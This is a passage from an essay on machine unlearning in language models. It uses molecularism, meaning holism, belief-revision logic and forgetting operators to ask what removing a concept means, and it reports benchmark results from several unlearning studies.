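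Their method prompts the model itself for facts about the target, in the form of triplets. It keeps the triplets that the original model confirms, trains the model to make them less likely, and then prompts it again. It also trains against the model's own prose descriptions of the target. The researchers removed 30 real people, one at a time, from each of two models. On Mistral-7B, the version that used gradient ascent brought both scores to zero, and the model could still answer 69.8% of the name questions and 84.0% of the fact questions about other people. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles also brought both scores to zero, but the model could then answer only 9.3% and 12.4% of those questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 49.3% and 70.3% with the new method, and 11.6% and 20.6% with gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles.

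The zeros are less impressive than they look because the researchers checked the model after every five passes through the data, up to fifty, and recorded the result as soon as both scores reached zero. The comparison mostly shows how much damage each method did before reaching that point.

The two halves of the method were also tested separately. After training against triplets alone, Mistral could give only 23.9% of the facts about a person from the name, but it could still give the name from a description 80.1% of the time. How much of the concept such a model has lost therefore depends on which direction one tests.

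The lists of triplets also included only 38.0% of the relevant facts that Mistral knew about a target, yet the model lost all the relevant facts. When the researchers prompted for particular types of relation, such as place of birth, coverage rose to 88.0%. Forgetting was still complete, and the share of facts that the model kept about other people rose from 84.0% to 89.1%. A zero score therefore can't show that a list was the right one, because a list that missed most of the facts also produced that score.

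Many of the triplets were false. GPT-4 accepted 68.6% of Mistral's and 54.9% of Llama's. False triplets are compatible with an inferential theory, since people also draw inferences from false beliefs. Someone who wants their personal data removed is presumably thinking of the true triplets, but might not want the false ones to stay either.

### Why stop after one link?

Under this definition, the concept of Stephen King includes the triplet (Stephen King, pen name, Richard Bachman) but not (Richard Bachman, wrote, *The Running Man*), because the second triplet doesn't mention King, even though he wrote the book.

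The number of links also depends on how someone writes the facts down. King's first novel, *Carrie*, came out in 1974. One can reach that date from King in two steps, through the novel, or in one step, with a relation like "published first novel in". The one-step version brings the date inside the concept, though the facts are the same.

Yamashita and colleagues justify the limit by noting that earlier research on what models know used the same format. That is a reasonable way to design a benchmark, but it gives no reason to think that a concept ends at that limit. Following the links a few steps further would cause a different problem by taking in much of what the model knows.

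They came close to a graded alternative in a case study of Jesus Christ. During removal, the model generated 37 different triplets about him, and GPT-4 accepted 35 as correct and scored them from 1 (peripheral) to 5 (central). Early triplets, such as his birth in Bethlehem, tended to score 4 or 5, while 2s and 3s became more common later. The researchers suggest that a developer might stop once the model produces mostly peripheral facts. This approach is closer to Quine's web than to molecularism, since it ranks facts without setting a boundary for the concept. The evidence is thin because it covers one person, and the researchers had already prompted GPT-4 to treat theology and biography as core and art as peripheral.

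The definition does not cover procedural knowledge, which includes the targets that matter most for safety. The paper's own example is how to make a bomb. A procedure has ordered steps, with quantities and conditions, and there may be no single entity that appears in every step. Its materials and tools also appear in many harmless procedures, so removing every fact about them would also remove a good deal of chemistry.

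### SUITE: 25 facts and 16 tiers

Peleg and colleagues specify in more detail both what a model should forget and what it should keep. Their dataset, SUITE, is the source of the Challenger results in the first section. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's conservatorship (the court order that gave other people control of her affairs). For Jobs and Spears, a model has to forget sensitive details about the person and keep the rest.

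For each topic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts, five that identify the event and twenty that give details. The researchers checked these facts with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has a direct, a reversed and an indirect question, and each question has fifteen variants. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of these variants elicits it from the model. The indirect questions appear only in the test, so they show whether forgetting extends to inferences that were not in the training.

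The other side of the boundary has 16 tiers of topics, numbered from 0 (closest to the target) to 15 (furthest). Salem has no tier 0. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 is the shuttle apart from the accident, tier 1 is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 8 is the Hindenburg and tier 15 is the International Space Station. Half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10 go into training, and tiers 11 to 15 are used only for testing. Other control questions copy the form of a forget question (how many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres?), reuse its words (how deep is Challenger Deep?) or ask for general knowledge.

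The order of the tiers is hard to defend in detail. Chernobyl is in tier 3, nearer to the Challenger disaster than Apollo 13 is, and the space station is ranked after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the tiers, and the researchers corrected them. The researchers acknowledge that a developer working on a single model could use that model to find the related topics.

### What better-drawn data changed

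For the results in the first section, Peleg and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a stand-in they built for an earlier dataset. The stand-in's retain data covered only tiers 1 to 5. They also trained the same model on SUITE's own data, and tested both versions with SUITE's questions about the Challenger disaster.

The table below compares six methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation. JensUn and its successor JensUn++, the researchers' own method, train the model to refuse. A fact counts as still known if any question recovers it, and retained knowledge is the average share of control questions the model answered correctly.

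| Method | Facts still known: earlier data | Facts still known: SUITE data | Retained knowledge: earlier data | Retained knowledge: SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Representation misdirection | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
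| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Every method except negative preference optimisation also retained more knowledge with the better data. Representation misdirection did not remove the facts properly with either dataset. With the better data, the share of facts still known only moved from 4% to 8% on direct questions, from 80% to 68% when indirect questions were added, and from 100% to 96% on reversed questions.

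After training on the earlier data, the model that had undergone representation misdirection produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions about things called Challenger. It gave readable answers when the researchers wrote "challenger" with a small c, so the training had apparently tied the gibberish to a particular string of characters. Indirect and reversed questions don't contain that string, which would explain why the model could answer them normally.

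Peleg and colleagues say that the retain set defines the effective forget set, because a developer can list the facts to forget but not everything else. A further experiment supports this. The researchers normally paired each retain question with a forget question in the same format. Without the pairing, the share of facts still known after GradDiff rose from 4% to 40%. In training, then, the contrasts between retain and forget questions help identify the concept, as constitutive inferences do in the philosophical theory.

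The effective boundary depends on the method as well as the data. With the same SUITE data, one method left no facts recoverable and another left all of them recoverable.

JensUn++ did best overall. It trains the model to say that it can't verify the information, even when it is partway through the answer. After JensUn++ was used to remove all four topics, one after another, from three models, only 3% of the facts remained in each. Questions in French or Spanish, scrambled questions, role-play and other disguises added at most two percentage points for any method. Reversed and indirect questions were generally the harder test, which suggests that auditors should vary the inference as well as the wording.

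Some of the knowledge had survived, however. In another experiment, the researchers used JensUn++ to remove the four topics together, then briefly trained the models on the retain questions. The share of facts the models knew then rose from 8% to 11% in Llama and from 10% to 12% in Qwen, but from 0% to 23% in Ministral, a small model from Mistral. The retain questions were not about the forgotten facts, so they are unlikely to have taught Ministral those facts again.

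JensUn++ also damaged knowledge just outside the target. Ministral's score on tier 0 fell from 38.7% to 29.3% after the one-by-one removals and to 22.7% after the joint removal. Llama refused to answer a question about what material covered the nose cap of the Challenger orbiter, which is a fact about the shuttle, not the accident. Peleg and colleagues write that finding the exact boundary with tier 0 "remains challenging".

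### Is a list that works a principled one?

The rules for choosing SUITE's facts were mostly rules for writing good test questions. Each answer should be one to four words long and contain a single detail, and any number should be one that a general history book would print. The rules also exclude questions with only two possible answers, because a model could guess. This leaves out which of the shuttle's two boosters failed, even though that is plainly part of what happened to Challenger.

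Some of the choices about which facts to forget and which to retain could easily have been different. The facts to forget about Spears's conservatorship include an incident from 2007, before it began, while one of the retain tiers covers celebrities' public mental health crises in the same period. The earlier dataset listed which NASA centre ran the shuttle programme as a fact to forget, but Peleg and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that dataset, thought it should be retained.

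SUITE's good results can't settle such cases. Its training and test questions are worded differently but cover the same 25 facts, so the results don't show whether a model has forgotten any other fact. This is a concern because the model in *Confess What You Know* was slow to forget facts missing from its list.

A list can have a good reason behind it that doesn't come from the concept. Devitt approaches meaning by asking what people use it for, which suggests asking what a removal is for. Suppose the purpose is to protect Steve Jobs's medical privacy. SUITE's forget facts include that Arthur Levinson, a member of Apple's board, advised Jobs on his cancer treatment. The purpose explains why the model should forget that Levinson gave this advice but can keep the fact that he sat on the board. Someone who wanted to remove Apple's internal affairs would divide the same facts differently, and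 neither person would be wrong about the concept of Steve Jobs.

Even a list chosen for a purpose may still fail to serve it, because the remaining facts may reveal one that should have been removed, as with Paris and the Eiffel Tower.

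## Meaning holism: concepts that cannot be changed one at a time

Molecularists need to distinguish the inferences that make up a concept from everything else a thinker believes, and since Quine they have struggled to do so. Meaning holists conclude that there is no such distinction. They hold that a concept's content depends on all the inferences that involve it, and through them on every other concept.

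The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual argument in three lines:

1. Some of a word's inferential properties are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are part of its meaning, all of them are.
3. So all of them are part of its meaning.

Atomists reject line 1. Molecularists accept it but reject line 2.

If both lines are true, the connections spread quickly. People infer that a squirrel is an animal, so "squirrel" is connected to "animal", which is connected to "koala", which is connected to "Australia". Even "building" is connected to "squirrel", because people infer that a squirrel isn't a building.

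Block thinks the usual support for line 2 is a fallacy. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, some inferences could matter to meaning and others not, even if nobody can find the exact boundary between them. He thinks the way people learn science is a better motive for holism. Students of Newton's mechanics can't learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" one at a time from definitions in everyday words, because no such definitions exist. They learn the terms together, by solving problems. It would be hard even to describe what it means to remove "mass" from a model and leave the rest of mechanics intact.

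### Mrs. T and President McKinley

The best-known case for holism comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983). Mrs. T, who had worked for his family, was a young woman when President William McKinley was assassinated in 1901. The assassination shocked her, and in her sixties she still liked to explain its effects on American politics. Then she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

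Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed at that point that McKinley had been assassinated. Nearly all said no, because someone who has no idea what death is can't believe that anyone was assassinated.

Stich contrasts this verdict with a theory on which beliefs are sentences stored in the head. He pictures the sentences on a tiny screen, which the illness gradually erased until almost nothing was left except "McKinley was assassinated". That sentence could still do everything it used to do. If someone restored the sentence "assassinated people die", the two would again lead Mrs. T to conclude that McKinley was dead. On this theory, she never lost the belief. Fodor went further, holding that a mind could have a single belief and no others.

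Stich admits that he idealised Mrs. T's illness, and he didn't want to rest his case on intuitions, which can change with the wording of the question. For removal, what Mrs. T could still do matters more than whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. If the assassination had been a secret, she would have kept revealing it, because her listeners knew what "assassinated" meant. If the aim had been to stop her reasoning about political murder, her illness would have achieved it while leaving her able to say the sentence about McKinley, but she also lost her concept of death.

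A model in Mrs. T's condition might also recover easily. If a user types the missing definitions into a prompt, the leftover sentence may combine with them as it did before. An auditor therefore has reason to care about what a leftover sentence could do when combined with other sentences, even if the belief is gone by common-sense standards.

### Trivial removal and impossible isolation

Taken strictly, holism has two odd consequences for removal. Let $R$ stand for all the inferential relations among a model's concepts, and $m_c(R)$ for the meaning that those relations give to a concept $c$. Strict holism then says:

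$$R \neq R' \;\Rightarrow\; m_c(R) \neq m_c(R') \quad \text{for every concept } c$$

Suppose a developer wants to remove Stephen King from a model but instead teaches it that the Seattle zoo has four elephants. This changes $R$, and so changes the meaning of every concept in the model, including KING. The model's old concept of King is gone, so by this standard any training removes any target. Yet the model now has a new and very similar concept of King and can still name *Carrie*.

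Isolation fails for the same reason. If the developer deletes a single fact about King, $R$ changes again, and so do the meanings of "novel", "horror" and "elephant". Since no edit can change the target alone, every edit fails the test for isolation. Every edit also passes the test for removal, so neither test can distinguish a careful edit from one that ruins the model.

The philosopher Eric Lormand tried to limit how far a change in meaning spreads by giving each concept many meanings. Margolis and Laurence discuss his example in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (1998). A boy called Larry has a concept BIRD with three meanings: a feathered flying animal, a thing his mother calls "a bird", and a thing similar enough to birds he already knows. If one of these changed, the other two could stay the same. This would help developers, who could delete some of a concept's meanings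 and keep the rest.

Margolis and Laurence reply that Larry's three meanings are themselves made of concepts. If he learns something new about feathers, FEATHER changes, and so does the first meaning of BIRD. Larry believes that birds are animals, so ANIMAL changes, followed by HUMAN and then MOMMY, which changes "a thing mommy calls a bird" too. The only meanings that would stay the same are ones that don't depend on the rest of the network, and those aren't holistic.

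### If every change of belief changes every meaning

Critics of holism regard this instability as its main problem. Someone who decides that dogs are not good pets after all seems to have changed their mind. On strict holism, they now mean something different by "dog" and "pet", so there is no single claim that they used to accept and now reject. Two people with different beliefs about dogs also cannot disagree about them, because they mean different things by "dog".

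Tests of removal face the same difficulty. An auditor asks a model the same question before and after unlearning and compares the answers. If strict holism is true, the question means something different to the model after unlearning, so the auditor can't say that the model has lost a particular fact. The comparison makes sense only if meaning can survive a change, and holists have proposed several ways it could.

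One proposal divides meaning into a "wide" part, which is roughly what a word refers to, and a "narrow" part, which is its role in the thinker's reasoning. Only the narrow part is holistic. A model can then be right about Stephen King before unlearning and wrong about the same man afterwards, which is enough for the auditor. But this restores only the atomist's boundary, around whatever refers to King. The facts about him belong to the narrow part, where nothing separates the facts to delete from those to keep. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also asked what connects the two parts, and why a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" while referring to the number four.

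Akeel Bilgrami proposes that context determines which beliefs matter to a concept's meaning. When someone offers a guest sugar for their coffee, the relevant beliefs are that sugar is sweet and has a certain colour and texture. Both people have those beliefs, so they mean the same thing by "sugar" in that conversation, however much else they disagree about. The list of relevant beliefs is short, as molecularists wanted, but it changes with the occasion. This approach could help a developer whose model only answers questions about a narrow topic, such as kitchen appliances. It is much less useful against an attacker, who chooses the context and can keep trying new ones.

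Others, including Robert Brandom, identify a concept by the inferences that a community endorses, or by those that people ought to make. On this view, retraining a model can't change the concept VIRUS, only how well the model handles it, and a panel of virologists could say what handling it well involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone still has to decide whose views count, and that experts change their minds about something every day. If every truth-preserving inference counts, the meaning of "gold" will change when gold becomes more expensive than platinum. The virologists would therefore have to leave some inferences out, which again raises the molecularist's problem of deciding which ones count.

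Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, denies that holism makes meaning unstable. Meaning could depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does, just as a student's final grade depends on every quiz, exam and piece of homework but usually stays the same if one quiz score goes up by a point. Jackman suggests that a word refers to whatever would make the most of a speaker's beliefs true, with more weight on the central ones. If someone comes to believe that elephants are afraid of mice, their word "elephant" still refers to elephants, because those are still the animals that best fit their beliefs.

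In the notation above, Jackman allows $R$ to change while $m_c(R)$ stays the same. The lesson about the zoo then no longer removes King, and a careful edit may leave other concepts unchanged. This view is closer to common sense, but it doesn't identify the beliefs that a developer would have to remove.

David Lewis's version, which Block reports, makes it easier to see how much must be removed. Suppose three inferences are closely tied to "if", and a thinker has the concept as long as they make any two of them. The thinker then loses the concept only when they lose at least two of the inferences. More generally, if a model needs at least $k$ of $n$ inferences to have a concept, a developer must remove $n-k+1$ of them, and it doesn't matter which. Someone still has to specify the inferences and the threshold. The rule also doesn't suit a person who wants one particular fact removed, such as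 their home address.

### Similar meanings without shared meanings

Perhaps the most natural reply is that meanings change constantly but usually only a little. Stich imagines future scientists with a very different theory of hydrogen, who say that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. People tend to feel that these scientists both do and don't share our belief about the Hindenburg. This reaction would make sense if meanings can be more or less similar, and a developer could then aim for a large change in the target and small changes elsewhere.

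Fodor and Lepore object that holists can't appeal to similarity of meaning, because similar meanings seem to require some identical ones. Two people seem to mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because they share most of their beliefs about cats, such as that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share those beliefs only if they mean the same thing by "mammal" and "pet", which strict holism denies.

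Paul Churchland gave a geometric answer, treating a pattern of activity in a group of neurons as a point in a space, so that two patterns are similar if their points are close together. Fodor and Lepore replied that someone must first choose the dimensions of the space, and that distances within one space cannot be used to compare its points with points in another. This matters because no two brains are wired alike. In 1998 Churchland proposed a mathematical way to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

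Language models offer a way to try out the geometric approach on words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, start with a very simple kind of model, which counts how often words occur near one another. The table below gives the counts from their toy example:

| Times it occurs near | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
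| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column is a vector that represents the word at its head. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which for counts like these runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions):

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

"Dog" and "cat" score 0.61, while "cat" and "bird" score 0.06. The model is holistic because a word's vector records only its relations to other words.

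Grindrod and colleagues then tested how unstable such a model is. They built one model from Gertrude Stein's 522,000-word novel *The Making of Americans*, and another from the novel plus a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. Adding the story slightly changed the similarity scores for "know". Its score with "understand", for instance, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass" changed much more. Its nearest neighbours were "chandeliers" and "prisms" in the first model, but "saucer" and "waiter" in the second, because the story is set in a café.

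A larger test gave similar results. The researchers trained a small neural network on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then trained another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed, but "atomism", which occurred nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, gained several new ones.

They conclude that meaning depends on a word's distances from other words and not on its exact position. Rotating the whole space would change every coordinate but none of these distances. Lists of neighbours can also be compared across spaces with different dimensions, which answers one of Fodor and Lepore's objections. The comparison still assumes something shared, because "understand" has to appear in both lists. But the shared item is a spelling, and a holist can accept that without conceding that any meanings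 are identical.

This gives a developer something to measure, but not a threshold. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree, or that researchers could find the threshold by seeing at what point people complain of misunderstanding. A developer would similarly have to judge how far "Stephen King" should move from its old neighbours and how much movement to tolerate in "horror".

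### Shared meaning and shared machinery

Large language models also start with a vector for each token and adjust it to the surrounding text, so "glass" can have one vector in a sentence about a café and another in a sentence about a chandelier. Grindrod and colleagues see this as a refinement of the same approach, but note that chatbots get further training that departs from it. They leave open whether patterns of use determine what words mean or only reflect it.

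The comparison with a count model does not hold for removal. A count model has a separate cell for each pair of words, so subtracting the counts from Hemingway's story leaves the model built from Stein alone. "Glass" is again associated with chandeliers, and the scores for "know" shift slightly. The deletion is exact even though the words' meanings are as interdependent as holism claims.

A trained network doesn't store each concept in a separate place. Whether changing one concept disturbs another depends on how far the network uses the same weights and activations for both. Researchers call this sharing entanglement. It differs from holism, which is a claim about meaning. Two concepts can depend on each other for their meaning in a system that stores them separately, and a network can use the same weights and activations for facts that have almost nothing to do with each other. We therefore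 need experiments to find out how much damage a removal will do, because we can't infer it from philosophical arguments for holism.

### Six models that read the same Wikipedia

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measured how much the forget set and the retain set overlapped in a model's internal representations. Every unlearning method it tested did worse when the overlap was high. But the comparison used different sets of data, which could have differed in ways other than overlap.

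Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unlearning target. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. In the special training, biology articles updated only these reserved components. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved components off so that the model would learn to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole network as usual.

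The six models received this treatment for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. By three measures, longer treatment left biology less entangled with other subjects, and the largest change came between 40% and 60%.

The researchers then removed biology from each model with three methods: representation misdirection, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their old values. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much worse each had become at predicting everything else at the point where all had become worse at predicting biology text by the same amount.

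Gradient ascent and representation misdirection did about a quarter as much damage to the least entangled models as to the most entangled one. With weight divergence, the damage to the least entangled models was about 1.3 times lower than to the most entangled one, and the margins of error overlapped. Representation misdirection did very little damage in either case, so its fourfold difference is a ratio between small numbers.

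Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test, because the retain set did not include these neighbouring subjects. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to them in the most entangled model. The same order was less clear with weight divergence, and there was no clear order with representation misdirection.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the study tested only one subject. Still, all six models were trained on the same articles, so "cell" and "organism" had the same relations to other words in each model's training data. The difference in how hard biology was to remove must therefore have come from how the models learned, not from the content of the articles. A developer who knows in advance what to remove might be able to make removal easier during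 training. Someone would still have to define what counts as biology. The study used a Wikipedia topic classifier for this, and the researchers suspect that articles in neighbouring subjects contained biology it had not labelled.

### Donkeys, mares and labradors

Work on image generators suggests that some damage is unavoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, treat a concept as a region of a model's internal activity, made up of the states from which it draws that thing. Under certain assumptions, they prove a lower limit on the harm to other concepts:

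$$\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. The harm, $\gamma$, is the average disturbance to the model's activity when it generates other things, and $L$ describes how sensitive its images are to such disturbances. If no prompt may produce a horse, and horses overlap with any other concept, the harm can't be zero.

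Of the thirteen methods tested, none both removed the target thoroughly and preserved its neighbours well. STEREO nearly stopped horses from appearing, even for prompts like "a jockey at the racetrack", but it also made the model worse at generating donkeys. Averaged over five targets, it scored 18.0 for preserving neighbours. SEOT scored 85.1, but the target still appeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts. STEREO's neighbour score ranged from 1.81 for dogs, where the estimated overlap was 0.89, to 31.96 for castles, where the overlap was 0.27.

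These scores depend heavily on what counts as a neighbour. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare". A mare is a horse, yet "mare" alone accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap reported for "horse". Someone who asked for dogs to be removed would probably want labradors removed too, so some of the reported damage looks like successful removal. The donkeys are a fairer example of harm. The formula gives a limit only after someone has chosen where to separate the target from its neighbours.

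### Why Nelson Mandela's birthday is at risk

If the damage from unlearning followed meaning, making a model forget an author should mostly affect what it knows about other authors and about people connected with that author. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested this by making one language model forget ten famous people and another forget invented authors. In their illustration, the targets are J. K. Rowling and Stephen King. Mark Twain is a neighbour by profession, and Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films, is a neighbour by association. They also tested a group that earlier work had overlooked, questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. For example, if the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?", this group might include "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

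To find such questions, Chang and Lee masked the names and counted how many single-character edits would turn one question into another. They then applied four unlearning methods, tuned to forget the target to about the same degree. Performance fell most on questions with a similar structure, for both the real people and the invented authors. Among the real people, it fell about the same amount for neighbours by profession and by association. It fell even further on questions that were close to the target in both structure and subject.

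The gap remained when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, which suggests that sentence structure may not be the whole explanation. The answer to a paraphrased question about Mandela's birthday is still a date of birth, so the model may be losing some of its ability to supply dates of birth, whatever the wording. Either way, nobody infers anything about Mandela from Rowling's birthday, so the damage doesn't follow the connections that holists usually have in mind.

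Adding questions of similar structure to the retain set protected that group best. With ordinary training on the retain data, it beat the other retain sets by an average of 14.7 percentage points. It also protected the other neighbours about as well as retain sets made from those neighbours did, and sometimes better. SUITE's control questions, which copy the form of a forget question, guard against the same problem. Chang and Lee studied only the removal of people, in models of seven and eight billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for dangerous knowledge or for larger models.

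Sentence structure also affects whether forgotten material comes back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training an unlearned model on harmless questions structured like the forgotten ones revived forgotten answers more than training on the same topic did. The paper distinguishes an answer's stock phrasing from the keywords that contain the fact to be forgotten, such as an author's name. Further training on similar sentences quickly restores the suppressed phrasing, and the keywords can then return with it. The paper proposes rewriting the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning, so that the model is less likely to suppress the phrasing instead of the fact.

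## The logic of withdrawing a belief or a term

Logic links a fact only to what implies it and what follows from it, so it connects fewer facts than holism does. A model can rederive a removed fact if it keeps everything that implies it, as with Paris and the Eiffel Tower. If we treat a model's knowledge as a set of sentences, we can prove some things about what we must remove along with a fact and what we can keep.

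### Three premises and no instructions

Suppose someone believes three things:

1. Anna is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Carl's father.
3. A father's mother is a grandmother.

They now want to stop believing that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Crossing out that sentence isn't enough, because the three premises still imply it. They also have to give up at least one premise, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

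Logicians call this operation contraction. The standard theory of it is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out how it works. Let $K$ be a set of beliefs and $p$ the belief to withdraw. A remainder is a part of $K$ that doesn't imply $p$, but would if one put back anything else from $K$. In the example there are three remainders, each missing one premise. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the contraction keeps whatever those have in common:

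$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \bot p)$$

Here $K \bot p$ is the set of all remainders. Selecting one remainder removes one premise, selecting two leaves only the one premise they share, and selecting all three leaves nothing. The AGM model applies this to sets that already contain all their logical consequences. The remainders of such sets are much larger, but someone still has to choose among them.

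Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations built in this way are exactly those that meet six conditions. After a contraction, the remaining beliefs must not imply $p$ (unless $p$ is a logical truth), must include nothing new, and must still contain all their own consequences. If $K$ did not imply $p$, it must stay the same, and removing logically equivalent sentences must give the same result. The sixth condition, recovery, is controversial. Unlearning often breaks the rule against new beliefs. The model that gave *The Sun Also Rises* as Stephen King's first novel had, in these terms, lost a true belief and gained a false one.

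Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched premise first. A law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so a scientist forced to choose should usually keep the law. By the same reasoning, the rule about grandmothers stays, and the choice is between the two facts about the family. Logic puts some limits on the ranking. For instance, no belief can be more entrenched than something it implies. Someone has to supply the rest of the ranking. A developer acting for Anna might drop the fact that she is Ben's mother, while one acting for Carl might drop the fact that Ben is his father. Removing the rule would help neither, because anyone who asks the question already knows what a grandmother is.

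### When a withdrawn belief brings others back

The recovery condition requires that withdrawing a belief and then accepting it again restores everything that was there before:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

The plus sign means adding $p$ and everything that then follows. Recovery seems right for someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it. It seems wrong for a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, recovery restores the belief that she had both a son and a daughter.

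This happens because a logically closed set contains many sentences that nobody would think to list. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so it can survive the contraction, and recovery requires that it does. When the new information that she had a child is added, the conditional then implies that she had a son.

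Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to a removal request. Someone believes that George is a criminal and a mass murderer. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer. A model that forgot in this way would be easy to exploit, because a user could restore the details by typing in something vague.

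Logicians have found it hard to do without recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called severe withdrawal, which removes too much. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, at least one of these beliefs can't be given up without losing the other. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in July 2026, finding a plausible contraction that avoids recovery for logically closed sets is still an open problem. Recovery fails for belief bases, which are lists of beliefs without all their consequences. A developer's list of facts is more like a belief base, so recovery need not apply to it, but the list leaves out consequences that someone could still draw.

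### Forgetting a word

A developer could remove a term instead of a belief. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, illustrate the difference with a menu. The host will serve red or white wine, white if fish is served and red if beef is served. These statements don't imply that fish is served, so withdrawing that belief changes nothing. Forgetting the term "fish" deletes the rule about fish and keeps everything else.

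The method for doing this goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Lin and Reiter (1994), in *Forget It!*, brought it into artificial intelligence. To forget a term $p$ in a theory $T$, replace it with "true" throughout, then with "false" throughout, and join the two results with "or":

$$\text{forget}(T, p) = T[p/\text{true}] \lor T[p/\text{false}]$$

Suppose $T$ consists of "$r$ implies $p$" and "$p$ implies $q$". For instance, if Rex is a labrador then he is a dog, and if he is a dog then he is an animal. To forget "Rex is a dog":

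- Put "true" for $p$. "$r$ implies true" holds automatically, and "true implies $q$" amounts to $q$.
- Put "false" for $p$. "$r$ implies false" amounts to "not $r$", and "false implies $q$" holds automatically.
- Join the results. "$q$ or not $r$" is the same as "$r$ implies $q$".

The dog has gone, but if Rex is a labrador, he is still an animal.

In general, $\text{forget}(T, p)$ still implies every consequence of $T$ that doesn't mention $p$. Let $\psi$ be such a consequence, and take any situation in which $\text{forget}(T, p)$ is true. In that situation, $T$ is true either with "true" in place of $p$ or with "false". If we set $p$ to that value, $T$ itself is true, so $\psi$ is true too. Since $\psi$ doesn't mention $p$, it was already true with the original value of $p$. Forgetting $p$ also adds no new consequences, because $T$ already implies $\text{forget}(T, p)$.

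*A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) uses this property to define forgetting for any logic. The result of forgetting a term is the set of all consequences of the theory that can be stated without it. This set is unique, so nobody has to choose between premises. The drawback is that forgetting removes the ability to talk about something, whereas contraction removes only a belief about it. Delgrande imagines a theory in which hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers. If climate change makes this false, forgetting "hummingbird" would remove the error, but also everything the theory contains about the birds' size and colouring.

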